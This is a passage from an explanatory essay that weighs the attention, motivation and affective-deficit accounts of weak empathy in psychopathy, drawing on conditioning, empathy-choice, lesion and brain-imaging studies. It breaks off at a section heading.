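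Other researchers have measured fear with simpler methods, and their results conflict. In fear conditioning, participants learn that a cue predicts something unpleasant. The cue is in plain sight and there is usually no competing task, so if the attention view is right, people with psychopathy should learn to fear it normally. *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning* reports that those with low anxiety did, and that people with psychopathy had larger amygdala responses than controls whatever their anxiety. By contrast, *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* reports little or no learned fear in the skin responses of a group of highly psychopathic criminals, with the strongest effect in men who scored high on the emotional traits. Yet the men with the weakest bodily reactions still rated the faces that predicted something unpleasant as more negative than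 the safe ones. They had noticed which faces predicted it, so their weak reactions are hard to explain as a failure of attention.

### From a red box to another person's pain

The attention view explains the gap between passive and instructed conditions in the same way. When the Dutch offenders watched the hand clips as they would watch a favourite film, they had no need to attend to the actors' feelings. When they were later asked to feel what an actor felt, those feelings became central to the task. Baskin-Sommers says that emotion is very rarely what people are trying to attend to, "unless you're basically in a therapy session". If she is right, most of life is more like the passive condition than the instructed one.

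The attention view also accounts for two findings that are hard to explain on the other views, the weak spontaneous responses to snakes and spiders and the result of the dot task. Neither is surprising if the problem is not specific to people or to emotion.

The weakness of this view is that prisoners in the shock experiments had another task to do, whereas those in the empathy experiments had none. A man lying in a scanner looking at a photograph of crushed fingers has little else to look at, so it is unclear what goal would keep him from noticing the pain. Shane and Groat's experiment is even harder to explain, because participants rated the strength of their own emotion after every picture, including on "watch" trials. Their feelings were therefore part of the task throughout, yet the high scorers' brains still responded less. The pictures also stayed on the screen for six seconds, while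 the bottleneck in the shock experiments depended on events a fifth of a second apart.

A defender of the view could reply that even a simple picture offers several things to notice. Someone might look at the car door, or wonder how the photographer got the shot. Research on startle provides some support for this. People with pronounced interpersonal and emotional traits reacted less strongly to unpleasant pictures when the pictures were complex. This reply would save the attention view, but only by changing its claim from saying that people with psychopathy miss things because they are busy with something else to saying that they habitually notice something other than the suffering, even when they are free to look at anything. That resembles a lack of interest, which is what the motivation view proposes.

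Another difficulty is that if attention were the whole problem, directing it to emotion should remove the differences, and in some experiments it did not. In the study by Decety, Chen and colleagues, high scorers still responded atypically when they imagined another person's pain. When researchers recorded brain waves while people viewed emotional pictures and words, making the emotion relevant to the task changed the responses of those with psychopathy only moderately, and they still differed from controls.

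Fear of a shock is also a poor model for empathy in one respect. The red box signals a threat to the prisoners themselves, so anyone who notices it has a reason to care, whereas a person can notice someone else's pain and remain unmoved. The startle experiments are good evidence that focusing attention elsewhere can hide a self-protective reaction in people with psychopathy, but they don't establish that it also hides a reaction to someone else's pain.

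### How large is the effect?

*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) covers 94 published and unpublished samples with a total of 7,340 participants. The average correlation between psychopathy and poor response modulation was 0.20, meaning that the average person with psychopathy did worse than about two-thirds of the people without it. The relationship held for both dimensions of psychopathy and for tasks with and without emotional content.

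This supports the theory, but only modestly for one meant to explain the disorder. A correlation of 0.20 means that psychopathy accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's performance. Two checks also suggested publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results may have been more likely to be published, so the true correlation could be lower. Smith and Lilienfeld also carried out a narrative review and found that the hypothesis conflicts with several replicated findings about psychopathy. They concluded that it is unlikely, at least in its present form, to be a comprehensive explanation, although its newer attentional versions might be useful for treatment.

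Supporters of the hypothesis replied in 2016. They welcomed the finding that the deficits extend to neutral material, which is a central claim of their hypothesis but not of the low-fear account. Their main complaint was that Smith and Lilienfeld had confused the theory with the tasks used to test it. They also objected that Smith and Lilienfeld had misread the hypothesis's predictions, overlooked how it had changed over the years, and used wording that favoured the low-fear account.

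This reply is partly persuasive. On the bottleneck model, people with psychopathy should do worse only under particular conditions. In the 2011 experiment that was one condition in four, so averaging across all four would have made a clear effect look small. A meta-analysis that pools forty years of assorted tasks could do the same. But the argument can also make the theory hard to disprove, because someone can always blame a disappointing result on the task's conditions. It is most convincing when researchers specify the conditions in advance, as Larson and colleagues did.

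Larson and colleagues describe an experiment in which White and colleagues (2012) showed fearful faces to young people with callous traits while they judged whether two lines were parallel. Their amygdala responded less to the faces than other young people's did when the judgment was easy, but not when it was hard. White and colleagues thought this counted against the attention bottleneck, since a more absorbing task should make the deficit worse. Larson and colleagues replied that a hard enough task uses up everyone's attention, so the comparison group also stops responding to the faces and no difference can appear. Both readings are reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

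The effect is also not much larger than the effect for simpler measures of control. *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 17 studies with 1,394 participants, found a correlation of −0.143 between psychopathy and the ability to stop an action on cue. The uncertainty in that figure is large enough to include a correlation of size 0.20. So it is unclear whether failing to shift attention is more characteristic of psychopathy than a mild general weakness in self-control, although Baskin-Sommers says that people with psychopathy don't show the usual impulse-control problems on standard tests.

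### Why distress, and why harm?

If people with psychopathy have narrow attention for everything, we still need to explain why they are known for callousness and not for absent-mindedness. Many people get absorbed in a task and fail to notice that a colleague is upset, but most of them have never committed a serious crime.

One answer is that people with psychopathy miss others' distress just as they miss other information outside their goal, and distress tends to lie outside a harmful goal. Someone robbing a shop is thinking about the till and the door, and the cashier's fear is relevant to neither. If this is right, people with psychopathy should also miss information that would help them. Baskin-Sommers illustrates this with a documentary about Robert Durst, a member of a wealthy New York property family who stole a sandwich from a supermarket while on the run from the police over a killing.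 He had about $500 in his pocket and $37,000 in his car. Her explanation is that the sandwich was the goal, and the risk of arrest was not part of it.

The evidence that people with psychopathy have trouble noticing distress in particular is mixed. Hoppenbrouwers, Munneke and colleagues (2017), in *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment*, found that fearful faces do not speed up attention in people with elevated psychopathic traits. However, *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (2024) measured reaction times to faces with different expressions in 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without. The data favoured, by about five to one, the conclusion that expression affected both groups alike. This is what one would expect if psychopathy does not affect responses to distress more than responses to other expressions, but it does little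 to explain cruelty.

The attention view has more trouble explaining people who hurt others while paying close attention to how they feel. A swindler who preys on lonely widows watches his victim's face for signs of doubt, so her feelings are part of his goal. If the findings of the shock experiments apply to him, he should respond normally to her fear and feel uncomfortable. Yet he carries on. He may treat her fear only as information about whether the trick is working. But if so, attending to an emotion is not enough to be moved by it, and something besides attention must explain why other people are moved and he is not.

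An experiment on regret that Baskin-Sommers describes raises a similar problem. Participants chose one of two circles, won or lost points, and then learned what the other circle would have given them. When asked how they felt, participants with high psychopathy scores reported as much regret as others, and sometimes more. But the regret did not influence their next choices, and this pattern predicted how often they had been in prison. An attention theorist can say that by the next round the regret was no longer part of the goal. Still, the result suggests that bringing out a feeling by asking about it may do little to change how the person acts afterwards.

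### Training attention in prison

If narrow attention causes the problem, training people to attend more broadly should reduce it. Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman reported a trial of this idea in 2015. Baskin-Sommers describes the participants as prisoners with substance use disorders whom staff had referred for treatment but who had not yet received any. The prisoners did computer exercises for an hour a week over six weeks.

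The exercises for psychopathy rewarded people for noticing context. In one game, choosing a picture of an elephant won points until, without warning, that choice began to lose points and the player had to switch to a giraffe. In another, the player reported whether a string contained letters, numbers or both, but which button to press depended on the colour of the box around it. In the last, players pressed a button to show which way a face was looking, or the opposite button if the face showed that day's target emotion, such as fear.

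The researchers randomly assigned some prisoners with psychopathy to a different programme, which trained them to manage their emotions and not overreact. This is a better comparison than no treatment because both groups spent time at a computer and saw graphs of their progress.

Prisoners with psychopathy improved at the exercises only if they did the context training. Baskin-Sommers concedes that this could have been a practice effect, since they started out so badly. The researchers had therefore tested everyone on different tasks before and after the training. Only the group with context training improved on these, by a small but statistically significant amount, and its startle response to threat was no longer weak. Two months later, that group's disciplinary reports were less severe than before, while the other programme made no real difference. Baskin-Sommers looked at severity first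 because whether a prisoner gets a report at all depends partly on his unit and the officer involved.

The disciplinary result is the most interesting because it is the only one that concerns behaviour outside the laboratory. But it covers only two months, and the Wisconsin laboratory calls the evidence preliminary. Baskin-Sommers sees the exercises as preparation for ordinary therapy, which tends to work poorly for people with psychopathy, and she does not think giving every prisoner an iPad will solve the problem.

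The trial is also weaker evidence for the attention view than it looks. One of the games required players to look for emotion in faces, so they practised emotion recognition as well as broad attention, and either might have produced the change. Baskin-Sommers acknowledges that the training may make processing more normal or may only build strategies that compensate for a remaining difference. The outcomes were startle, laboratory tasks and prison discipline, so the trial did not measure whether participants responded more to other people's suffering when nobody asked them to.

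### Sad faces and angry faces

Newer work hasn't settled whether the problem is attention or emotion. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli* (2025) notes that most studies that build on Lykken's work support a weaker fear response in psychopathy, but that attention theorists dispute whether this reflects a true emotional deficit. Its own results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits may enjoy frightening things, and enjoyment could weaken a startle response without any failure of attention.

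A 2026 study by Nastassia Riser and colleagues tested 94 men in a jail in the American Midwest for a different kind of attention problem (Hedrih, 2026, *When made to feel sad, men with psychopathic traits shift their visual focus to anger*). On each trial, a neutral face and an emotional one flashed up side by side, then an asterisk appeared where one of them had been, and the men pressed a button in response. Men who responded faster when the asterisk replaced a sad face were probably already looking there. After the first round, the researchers asked each man to describe a time when he had felt very sad, then repeated the task.

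In the first round, psychopathic traits made no difference to where the men looked. After the sad memory, men with higher scores directed their attention away from sad faces and towards angry ones. They also reported feeling sad, which would be unexpected if they were numb to sadness. Riser and colleagues interpret the results as support for the *negative preception hypothesis*, which holds that people with psychopathy do feel negative emotions but automatically turn away from things that make them feel vulnerable.

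If narrow attention to the goal were the explanation, as Newman proposes, high scorers should have been less affected by every kind of face, because the faces were irrelevant to finding the asterisk in both rounds. Instead, their attention depended on the emotion in the face and on their own mood. The hypothesis that people with psychopathy avoid distress also better explains why they would miss distress in particular.

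The evidence for this hypothesis is still thin. David Kosson, one of the study's four authors, proposed it with colleagues in 2018, so this is not an independent test. All 94 men recalled a sad event, so the researchers cannot tell whether sadness caused the change or whether any upsetting memory, or simply repeating the task, would have had the same effect. The men's reports of sadness have the usual weakness of self-report in psychopathy. Looking at a photograph of a sad stranger is also much less demanding than being in a room with someone who is crying. If the result holds up, looking away from sadness would be a way of managing one's feelings, and the next question would be what would motivate someone to look.

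## The motivation view: empathy is available but seldom chosen

A man sees a charity worker holding a photograph of a hungry child and crosses the road. He crosses because he can empathise, and if he stopped he would feel bad and probably give away ten pounds.

On the motivation view, people with psychopathy have this ability too and avoid using it for similar reasons. They avoid it more often because sharing other people's feelings is worth less to them or has more drawbacks for them.

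### Reasons to empathise and reasons not to

In *Empathy* (2014), the psychologist Jamil Zaki proposed a motivational account of empathy in people generally, starting from conflicting evidence. People often take on others' feelings without meaning to. For example, newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, and Adam Smith noticed in the eighteenth century that crowds watching a tightrope walker twist their own bodies. Yet people empathise less with supporters of a rival team, and less when other bystanders are watching the same person suffer. Empathy would not vary in this way if it were purely a reflex.

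Zaki argues that people have motives both to empathise and to avoid it. Sharing someone's suffering is unpleasant, it can lead people to give away money or time, and it gets in the way of competing, as it would for a boxer who felt every punch he landed. But sharing joy is pleasant, empathy brings people closer, and others think well of those who show it.

People act on these motives in several ways. The man who crosses the road to avoid the charity worker is choosing his situation. If the worker stops him anyway, he can turn his attention to his phone. If he looks at the photograph, he can reappraise it, for example by telling himself that the charity spends most of its money on advertising.

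People need not avoid empathy deliberately. Zaki cites a brain-wave study in which people responded less to the pain of members of another group within about 200 milliseconds of seeing it. Nobody weighs pros and cons that fast, so if motives produced the difference, they did so before any conscious decision. When supporters of the motivation view say that someone "chooses" not to empathise, they can mean something much closer to a habit.

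The motivation view overlaps with the attention view because one way people avoid empathy is by directing their attention elsewhere. Both views could explain why a man with psychopathy failed to notice that his neighbour was crying. On Newman's model, he couldn't easily shift his attention from what he was doing, whereas on Zaki's account he had no reason to.

### Choosing between two decks of cards

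Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, used the *empathy selection task* to test how willing people are to empathise. In the strictest version, a participant sees two decks of cards, labelled only A and B, and clicks one. If she clicks the empathy deck, she might see a photograph of an angry man, with instructions to try to feel what he feels and write three keywords describing his emotional experience, such as "betrayed, tense, furious". If she clicks the other deck, she has to identify his emotion from the outside and write three keywords describing his facial expression. Either way, she has to wait ten seconds before submitting, so neither deck saves time. She makes this choice 40 times.

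The two decks therefore differ mainly in whether she has to share the feeling. Nobody asks her to help the man or donate anything, so empathy can't cost her money.

People still avoided empathising. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, the average effect was −0.64 standard deviations, meaning that roughly three in four people chose the empathy deck less than half the time. They rated empathising as more effortful and unpleasant, and felt less successful at it. They avoided sharing pleasant emotions about as much as unpleasant ones, so they were not just protecting themselves from other people's suffering. The avoidance disappeared when feedback made participants feel competent at empathising.

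Amanda Ferguson, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht followed this up in 2020 with seven experiments involving 1,348 people. Participants were more willing to empathise with a loved one than with a stranger, and felt they were better at it.

Ordinary people also often decline to empathise when they have an easy alternative. On the motivation view, psychopathy is an extreme version of this common tendency, which fits the evidence that psychopathic traits lie on a continuum.

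The task may partly measure a general dislike of effort, though, because someone who dislikes effort will avoid the harder deck whether or not it involves empathy. Online workers chose empathy on about 31 per cent of trials and students in a laboratory on about 42 per cent, although the two groups scored about the same on questionnaires about concern and perspective-taking. The online workers probably chose it less often because people paid per task want to finish with as little work as possible.

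The same researchers gave the task to 89 people twice, two weeks apart, to see whether it ranks people consistently. About two-thirds of the variation in scores came from stable differences between people (reliability was 0.67 online and 0.65 in the laboratory). The questionnaires were more reliable, at about 0.8. The task is therefore good enough to study differences between people, but it will understate real relationships. If the true correlation between psychopathic traits and avoiding empathy were 0.30, a study using the task would find about 0.24, even with a perfect measure of psychopathy.

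The task also differs from the scanning experiments in what it measures. Cameron and colleagues point out that people may share feelings spontaneously once they are in a situation and still choose whether to enter it. Their task measures that choice, whereas the offenders in the scanner responded weakly after they had already seen the trapped fingers or the slapped hand. A supporter of the motivation view has to say that the offenders avoided empathy at this later stage, by directing their attention elsewhere or thinking about the picture differently, and the deck choices don't test that.

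### Psychopathy as a strategy

Lindsay Groat and Matthew Shane, who ran the experiment in which offenders increased and decreased their emotional responses, set out a motivational account in *A Motivational Framework for Psychopathy* (2020). They group existing theories by the deficit they blame, either insensitivity to emotional or unpleasant information or an inability to allocate attention well in complex situations. They argue that newer findings are hard to fit into either kind of theory and that successful treatments based on these theories have been slow to arrive. They propose that psychopathy instead stems from more strategic, motivated processes.

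Offenders' responses rise when someone asks them to empathise, and what people with psychopathy respond to depends on what is at stake. Both findings seem to count against a deficit. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologist F. J. Schmauk, cited by Groat and Shane, offenders with psychopathy were poor at learning to avoid electric shocks or being told they were wrong, but learned as well as others when their mistakes cost them money. A general inability to learn from punishment would have shown up in all three conditions.

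The psychiatrist Liane Leedom similarly argues that theories of psychopathy should explain why people with psychopathy behave as they do, and that theories about weak emotion or weak inhibition don't. Weak inhibition can explain why someone doesn't stop themselves from doing something, but not why they wanted to do it. People seek out antisocial behaviour because they get something from it, so in her view only a theory of motivation can explain it.

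These arguments work better against the affective-deficit view than against the attention view. Newman and his colleagues would also predict that responses rise on request, and they could say that money was part of the players' goal in a way that shocks were not. The motivation view better explains the swindler who watches a widow's feelings closely and cheats her anyway. In Zaki's account, he might remain unmoved because feeling her distress would interfere with taking her money.

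But "strategic" poorly describes much of what people with psychopathy do. The PCL-R includes impulsivity and poor self-control, and Robert Durst had nothing to gain by stealing a sandwich he could easily have paid for. Groat and Shane's framework seems to fit the interpersonal traits in Factor 1 better than the lifestyle traits in Factor 2.

If the framework is right, treatment cannot rely on practice alone, because someone who can empathise but sees no point in it also needs a reason to do so.

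### Empathising for someone else's benefit or one's own

*High Psychopathic Trait Individuals' Decisions to Empathize are Influenced by Power Dynamics*, a 2024 preprint, describes a test of this idea with 158 psychology students in Canada. It doesn't appear to have been published in a journal since. The students filled in questionnaires on psychopathy and on their motives for empathising, then did the *Empathic Choice Task*. On each trial, they read about a person's situation and chose to empathise for that person's benefit, to empathise for their own benefit, or just to observe.

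In an invented example, a student imagines supervising a new colleague who has made a serious mistake and is close to tears. He could try to feel what she feels, either to comfort her or to work out whether she would now agree to take his weekend shifts, or he could simply watch.

The researchers predicted that psychopathic traits would affect why students empathised but not how often. The prediction about frequency held. Students chose one of the two kinds of empathy on 74 per cent of trials, and this share was much the same at every level of psychopathic traits.

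The second prediction mostly failed. Students with higher total scores did not choose self-interested empathy more often, or generous empathy less often. But results on two subscales of the questionnaire went in the expected direction. Students who scored high on Machiavellian egocentricity, a ruthless and self-centred attitude to others, chose self-interested empathy more often, and those who scored high on social influence chose generous empathy less often.

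The researchers then looked at who had power in each situation. Higher psychopathic traits were associated with more self-interested empathy when the student had power over the other person, and with more generous empathy when the other person had power over the student. In the example, a student with strong psychopathic traits would be more inclined to use his tearful colleague if he had power over her, and to comfort her if she were his boss.

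This would be a striking result, because it is hard to see why an inability to empathise would depend on who is in charge. But the researchers looked for it only after their prediction had failed, and the effect was only a "trend", short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The abstract presents it as a finding without mentioning this.

*Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, a separate study, gives the idea some support. It reports that people with high scores for primary psychopathy, roughly the interpersonal and emotional traits, were fair selectively, when the other person could punish them for unfairness. It also notes that psychopathy goes with difficulty recognising fear and sadness in others, but not anger or disgust. The motivation view can explain this pattern, because anger warns of revenge, whereas a victim's fear poses no threat. The affective-deficit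 view explains it equally well, because it predicts a particular weakness in responding to distress.

People with psychopathic traits may empathise less, or they may empathise for different reasons. Taken at face value, the students' choices fit the second claim better, though the evidence for it is weak. Supporters of the motivation view need something closer to the first claim, because they want to explain why high scorers respond weakly when they simply watch.

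The task could have missed a difference in how often students choose empathy. Two of the three options involved empathy, so a student who clicked at random would have chosen it 67 per cent of the time, not much less than the 74 per cent the researchers observed. With 158 students, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

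More importantly, students saw empathising as an option on the screen in every trial, though nobody told them to choose it. The task therefore falls between a passive condition and an instructed one. A person who never thinks of empathising in ordinary life might still choose it from a list.

### Wanting to feel angry

If people with psychopathy empathise when it seems worthwhile to them, it helps to know which emotions they want to feel. In *Emotion goals*, Spantidaki Kyriazi, Bogaerts and colleagues (2021) asked 148 students and 520 members of the public how much they wanted to feel anger, fear, sadness and joy. They also asked how pleasant and how useful people found each emotion, since someone might want to feel angry before a confrontation without enjoying the anger.

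On average, people wanted to feel joy most. People with higher psychopathic traits wanted more negative emotion, mainly anger, and somewhat less joy, although the joy result was less robust. Both usefulness and pleasantness seemed to help explain these preferences, depending on the emotion.

This supports the idea that people with psychopathic traits manage their emotions for different purposes than other people do. It doesn't help to explain why offenders responded weakly to snakes and spiders in Shane and Groat's experiment. If the offenders were avoiding unpleasant feelings, one would expect people with high psychopathic traits to want less negative emotion, but the survey found that they wanted more. Wanting to feel angry may be different from wanting to feel frightened or disgusted, but then a general motive to avoid unpleasant feelings can't be the explanation.

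People's reports of what they want may be inaccurate, so the same group also looked for signs of motives that people don't have to put into words. *A multi-method investigation of motive dispositions* (Spantidaki Kyriazi, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2024) reports on three tests of 125 students at a Dutch university. In one, a questionnaire, students with higher psychopathic traits placed less value on intimacy. In another, a *social discounting* task, students chose between keeping an imaginary sum of money and sharing it with someone at a given social distance, from their closest friend or relative to a near stranger. Most people share less as the distance grows. Students with higher psychopathic traits shared less even with people very close to them.

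For the last test, the researchers attached sensors to students' faces to measure the muscles used in smiling and frowning as they viewed images of friendly and hostile interactions. They told the students that the sensors measured skin conductance, to discourage posing. Students low in psychopathic traits reacted more positively to the friendly images than to the hostile ones, while students high in these traits reacted equally positively to both.

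This is the most interesting of the three results, because a tiny muscle movement is hard to fake if you don't know that anyone is measuring it. It suggests that people with high psychopathic traits may not find friendliness more rewarding than conflict, and so have less reason to empathise or do other things that lead to friendliness. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, but not the analysis behind this result. The students were also mostly women, with an average age of 21, and differ in many ways from the men in prisons on whom most psychopathy research is based.

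### Choosing empathy without showing it

Two studies of people with brain damage bear on how much the deck choices reveal. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) gave the empathy selection task to 21 patients with damage to the amygdala on one side of the brain, 22 patients with damage elsewhere and 24 healthy people. The patients with amygdala damage chose the empathy deck on 43 per cent of trials, compared with 39 per cent for the patients with other damage and 52 per cent for the healthy group, and the differences were not statistically significant. Many theories link a poorly functioning amygdala to callousness, so one might have expected the patients with amygdala damage to avoid empathy.

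The patients with amygdala damage also didn't find the empathy deck more unpleasant than the other one, though both comparison groups did. Yet the patients didn't choose it more often, as they should have if unpleasantness were the main thing keeping people from empathising.

Scheffer and colleagues conclude that willingness to empathise can survive damage that impairs the ability to recognise emotions. But they did not show that these patients had trouble recognising emotions, and people with damage on only one side often recognise them better than people with damage on both. The groups were also so small that the study could reliably detect only a large difference.

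The same team's second study, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), raises a bigger problem. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead near the midline, often lose their concern for others' feelings and for social rules, and doctors have called the result "pseudopsychopathy". Scheffer and colleagues predicted that 13 such patients would avoid empathy, but the patients chose the empathy deck on 47 per cent of trials, slightly more often than either comparison group.

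These patients may be willing to empathise but bad at it, or their choices between two decks may be a poor guide to what they do when nobody offers them a choice. In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a bargaining game, with no mention of empathy. Most people were more generous to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with this kind of damage were not.

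Scheffer and colleagues compare their patients with people with psychopathy, who also tend to "talk a good game" in a structured laboratory setting and then behave badly outside it. If this is right, a person with psychopathy could choose empathy as often as anyone else in a computer task and still show little of it at home. The students' choices in the Empathic Choice Task may also not reflect how often they empathise in daily life.

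### Is "unmotivated" a new name for "unempathetic"?

Saying that a man ignored his crying neighbour because he wasn't motivated to empathise explains nothing if the only evidence for his lack of motivation is that he ignored her. The experiments on instruction partly share this problem. They show that offenders respond more when asked than when not asked, but calling the difference "motivation" describes it without identifying what the offenders wanted.

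One reply is that researchers can measure motives separately from empathy. The studies of emotion goals and facial reactions did this, and found that people with higher psychopathic traits want and enjoy somewhat different things. But these studies did not test whether those motives are linked to empathy, for example whether the students who smiled at conflict also responded least to another person's pain.

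The motivation view predicts that empathy should vary with the stakes, rising when a powerful person is watching or when there is something to gain. A simple lack of empathy would not predict this. The power effect and the selective fairness fit the prediction, but the first is statistically weak and the second concerns fairness, which doesn't require empathy. Experiments that change the incentives directly are a stronger test. Groat (2021), in *Influencing motivation to empathize in individuals with heightened psychopathic traits*, ran three studies to see whether conditions designed to influence empathy worked differently in people with higher psychopathic traits. Other researchers have measured how hard people with psychopathic traits will work for someone else's reward.

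The view can also become too flexible to test. The students in the Empathic Choice Task reported more self-interested motives on the questionnaire as their psychopathic traits rose, but their choices in the task did not show the same pattern. The researchers suggest that students with high psychopathic traits may have been managing the impression they made. That is possible, but if low empathy is explained as a lack of motivation and high empathy as strategic self-presentation, no result could count against the theory. To avoid this, its supporters have to predict when people with psychopathy will empathise.

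The samples are another weakness. Most of the direct evidence on motives in psychopathy comes from students, and in the Empathic Choice Task they only said what they would do. Someone reading about a tearful colleague can claim he would comfort her without having to do it. Defenders can fairly reply that psychopathic traits occur throughout the population, so students can tell us something about offenders, and that the experiments on instruction did test offenders. But those offenders were told what to do, and only the students were free to choose, so neither group provides evidence about what offenders do when they can choose.

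Low motivation might also have an emotional cause. PsyPost's *Study sheds new light on why it makes sense to psychopathic individuals* (2019) reports research by Joseph Sakai and colleagues at the University of Colorado, who suggest that people with psychopathic traits live in a world "relatively lacking in positive emotional responses" and so are less likely to help others. Most people feel some pleasure at a friend's relief. Someone who doesn't has less reason to help and may sensibly decide not to.

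Zaki's theory can include this, since pleasure is one of the reasons he gives for empathising. A motivational explanation and an emotional one can then both be true of the same person. He doesn't find empathising worth the effort because he feels little when he does it. Paying him or asking him nicely might get him to make the effort without giving him the feeling that makes other people empathise without being paid or asked.

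## The affective-deficit view: something is still missing when empathy is instructed

Supporters of the motivation view can count weak feeling as one influence on whether a man chooses to empathise. On the affective-deficit view, weak feeling is the underlying problem. It begins in childhood, makes it easier for him to hurt people, and remains even when he empathises on request.

### How distress teaches a child not to hurt people

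James Blair calls his version of this view the *integrated emotion systems* theory. Künecke, Mokros and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* before testing one of its predictions.

Suppose a four-year-old pushes his sister off a swing because he wants a turn, and she starts to cry. Most children find a frightened or sad face unpleasant in itself, even if no adult scolds them. The boy's amygdala links that unpleasantness to what he has just done. After several such episodes, the thought of pushing someone becomes unpleasant too, and he holds back even when he wants the swing. Happy faces reinforce behaviour instead, so if he gives his sister a turn and she beams at him, he becomes a little more likely to do it again.

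According to Blair, the amygdala works poorly in people with psychopathy, so these links form weakly or not at all. When a boy like this pushes his sister and gets the swing, her crying barely troubles him, so he learns that pushing works. Decety and colleagues also stress the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people choose between actions by how well they expect each to turn out. They cite an argument that a morality based on care for others depends on this region and the amygdala working together.

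Blair's theory explains why people with psychopathy are callous and not merely absent-minded, which the attention view struggles to do. It also explains how a swindler can watch a widow's face closely, recognise her fear and cheat her anyway, because he never learned to mind causing it. Blair's proposal of a general problem with learning from reward and punishment is harder to defend, since the offenders in Schmauk's 1970 experiment learned as well as others when their mistakes cost them money.

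There is good evidence for the first step, the weak response to distress. *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (Deming, Dargis and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies, published between 1976 and 1997, in which people with psychopathy sweated less than others in response to someone else's distress. Decety and colleagues cite two brain-imaging studies of children with conduct problems. When these children saw pictures of people in pain, their anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex responded less than those of other children, and the response was weaker in those with more callous traits.

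The second step, in which the weak response prevents learning, is mostly an inference. To observe it, researchers would have to measure young children's responses to distress and then follow them for years to see whether the weak responders learned less from making others cry. Without such evidence, the weak response could also be a result of hurting others, since a child who does so often may get used to tears.

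### What an instruction could add

A colour-blind driver stops at red lights because he knows that the red lamp is at the top. If a researcher asked him at a junction which lamp was lit, he would answer correctly every time, and she might conclude that he sees colours normally. She would learn more by showing him a single lamp in a dark room, where he couldn't use its position to identify the colour.

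Most people wince at a photograph of crushed fingers before they have thought about it. On the affective-deficit view, an offender with psychopathy doesn't, but an experimenter's request can prompt him to imagine or work out the pain deliberately. This takes longer and requires effort, but it may raise activity in many of the same brain regions. That would explain why the high scorers in Shane and Groat's experiment had to make an effort to reach the level that others reached by watching.

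If the affective-deficit view is right, some difference should remain under instruction, either in the brain's response or in how well people do on hard tasks. Chang and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this prediction. In both, people with psychopathy or callous traits judged others' feelings as accurately as the comparison group, but with atypical brain activity. In one, adolescents with conduct disorder and strong callous traits had a weaker amygdala response while they judged cartoons. However, the researchers measured the response over the whole trial, so the weaker response may reflect the adolescents' first reaction to the picture and not the judgment. It is also unclear whether a scan can show that someone is using a compensating route to reach the same judgment.

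### One's own pain and someone else's

The best evidence for this view is an experiment by Decety and colleagues in which high scorers still responded atypically to another person's pain. The 121 prisoners saw 120 pictures of hands and feet in either painful situations, such as a finger caught in a drawer, or similar but harmless ones, such as a hand on the drawer's handle. Before each block of pictures, the researchers told them to imagine the situations happening either to themselves or to someone else.

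When the prisoners imagined themselves in pain, the right anterior insula, the middle part of the cingulate cortex and several other regions responded more strongly in the 37 who scored high on psychopathy than in the 40 who scored low. The right amygdala responded at every level of psychopathy. When they imagined someone else in pain, the insula and cingulate cortex responded more weakly in the high scorers than in the low scorers, and the amygdala responded only in the low scorers.

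So the high scorers were not numb to pain, and eye tracking confirmed that they were watching the screen. The researchers had also matched the groups on age, IQ and past drug use, which removes some of the usual doubts about comparing offenders. Decety and colleagues cite a study in which young people with psychopathic traits also showed weaker amygdala and insula responses when they imagined injuries to others, but not when they imagined their own.

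While prisoners imagined another person's pain, Factor 1 scores had modest correlations with the insula response (−0.27) and the amygdala response (−0.26), accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in each. Factor 2 scores, which measure lifestyle and antisocial traits, had almost the same correlation with the insula response (−0.25). If shallow emotion explained the insula result, one would expect Factor 2 to matter less.

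High scorers also had more activity than low scorers in two regions when they imagined someone else in pain, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which people use to control their thoughts deliberately. An effort to compensate could explain this. But Larson and colleagues found extra activity in a similar region when prisoners with psychopathy ignored a threat, and attributed it to concentration.

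The other region was the ventral striatum, which responds when people expect a reward. Decety and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathy may find others' distress pleasurable, and they note that the same region responds when healthy people enjoy someone's misfortune. If so, psychopathy involves a partly reversed response as well as a missing one. The evidence for this is thin, because ventral striatum activity does not prove pleasure and its correlation with Factor 1 was only 0.21. Decety and colleagues say that the activity was related to Factor 1 and not Factor 2, but they also report a relationship with Factor 2 in the same region, with a larger test statistic.

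The main problem is the instruction, "Imagine that these situations are happening to someone else". Participants were not told to feel what the other person feels, as they were in the Dutch instruction, or to care about him. The pictures showed a stranger's hand or foot, so someone told to imagine that it belonged to somebody else might have done little more than look at it normally. There was also no passive condition, so the results cannot show whether the instruction narrowed the gap. They show that a gap can exist when another person's pain is the explicit topic, but not that it persists when high scorers are trying to share the pain.

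The result for imagined pain of one's own may be more useful to the affective-deficit view. It suggests that the Dutch offenders could have produced nearly normal responses, when asked to feel with an actor, by imagining the slap landing on their own hand. High scorers respond to their own imagined pain at least as strongly as anyone else. Decety and colleagues propose using this in therapy, by having some people with psychopathy first imagine themselves in pain or distress so that they start to attach emotion to the effects of their actions on others.

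The finding may not apply to women. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports on a large sample of imprisoned women who viewed painful and harmless situations. Psychopathy scores were not significantly related to how strongly any brain region responded, but they were related to how activity in different regions rose and fell together.

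### Judging what a hidden face would show

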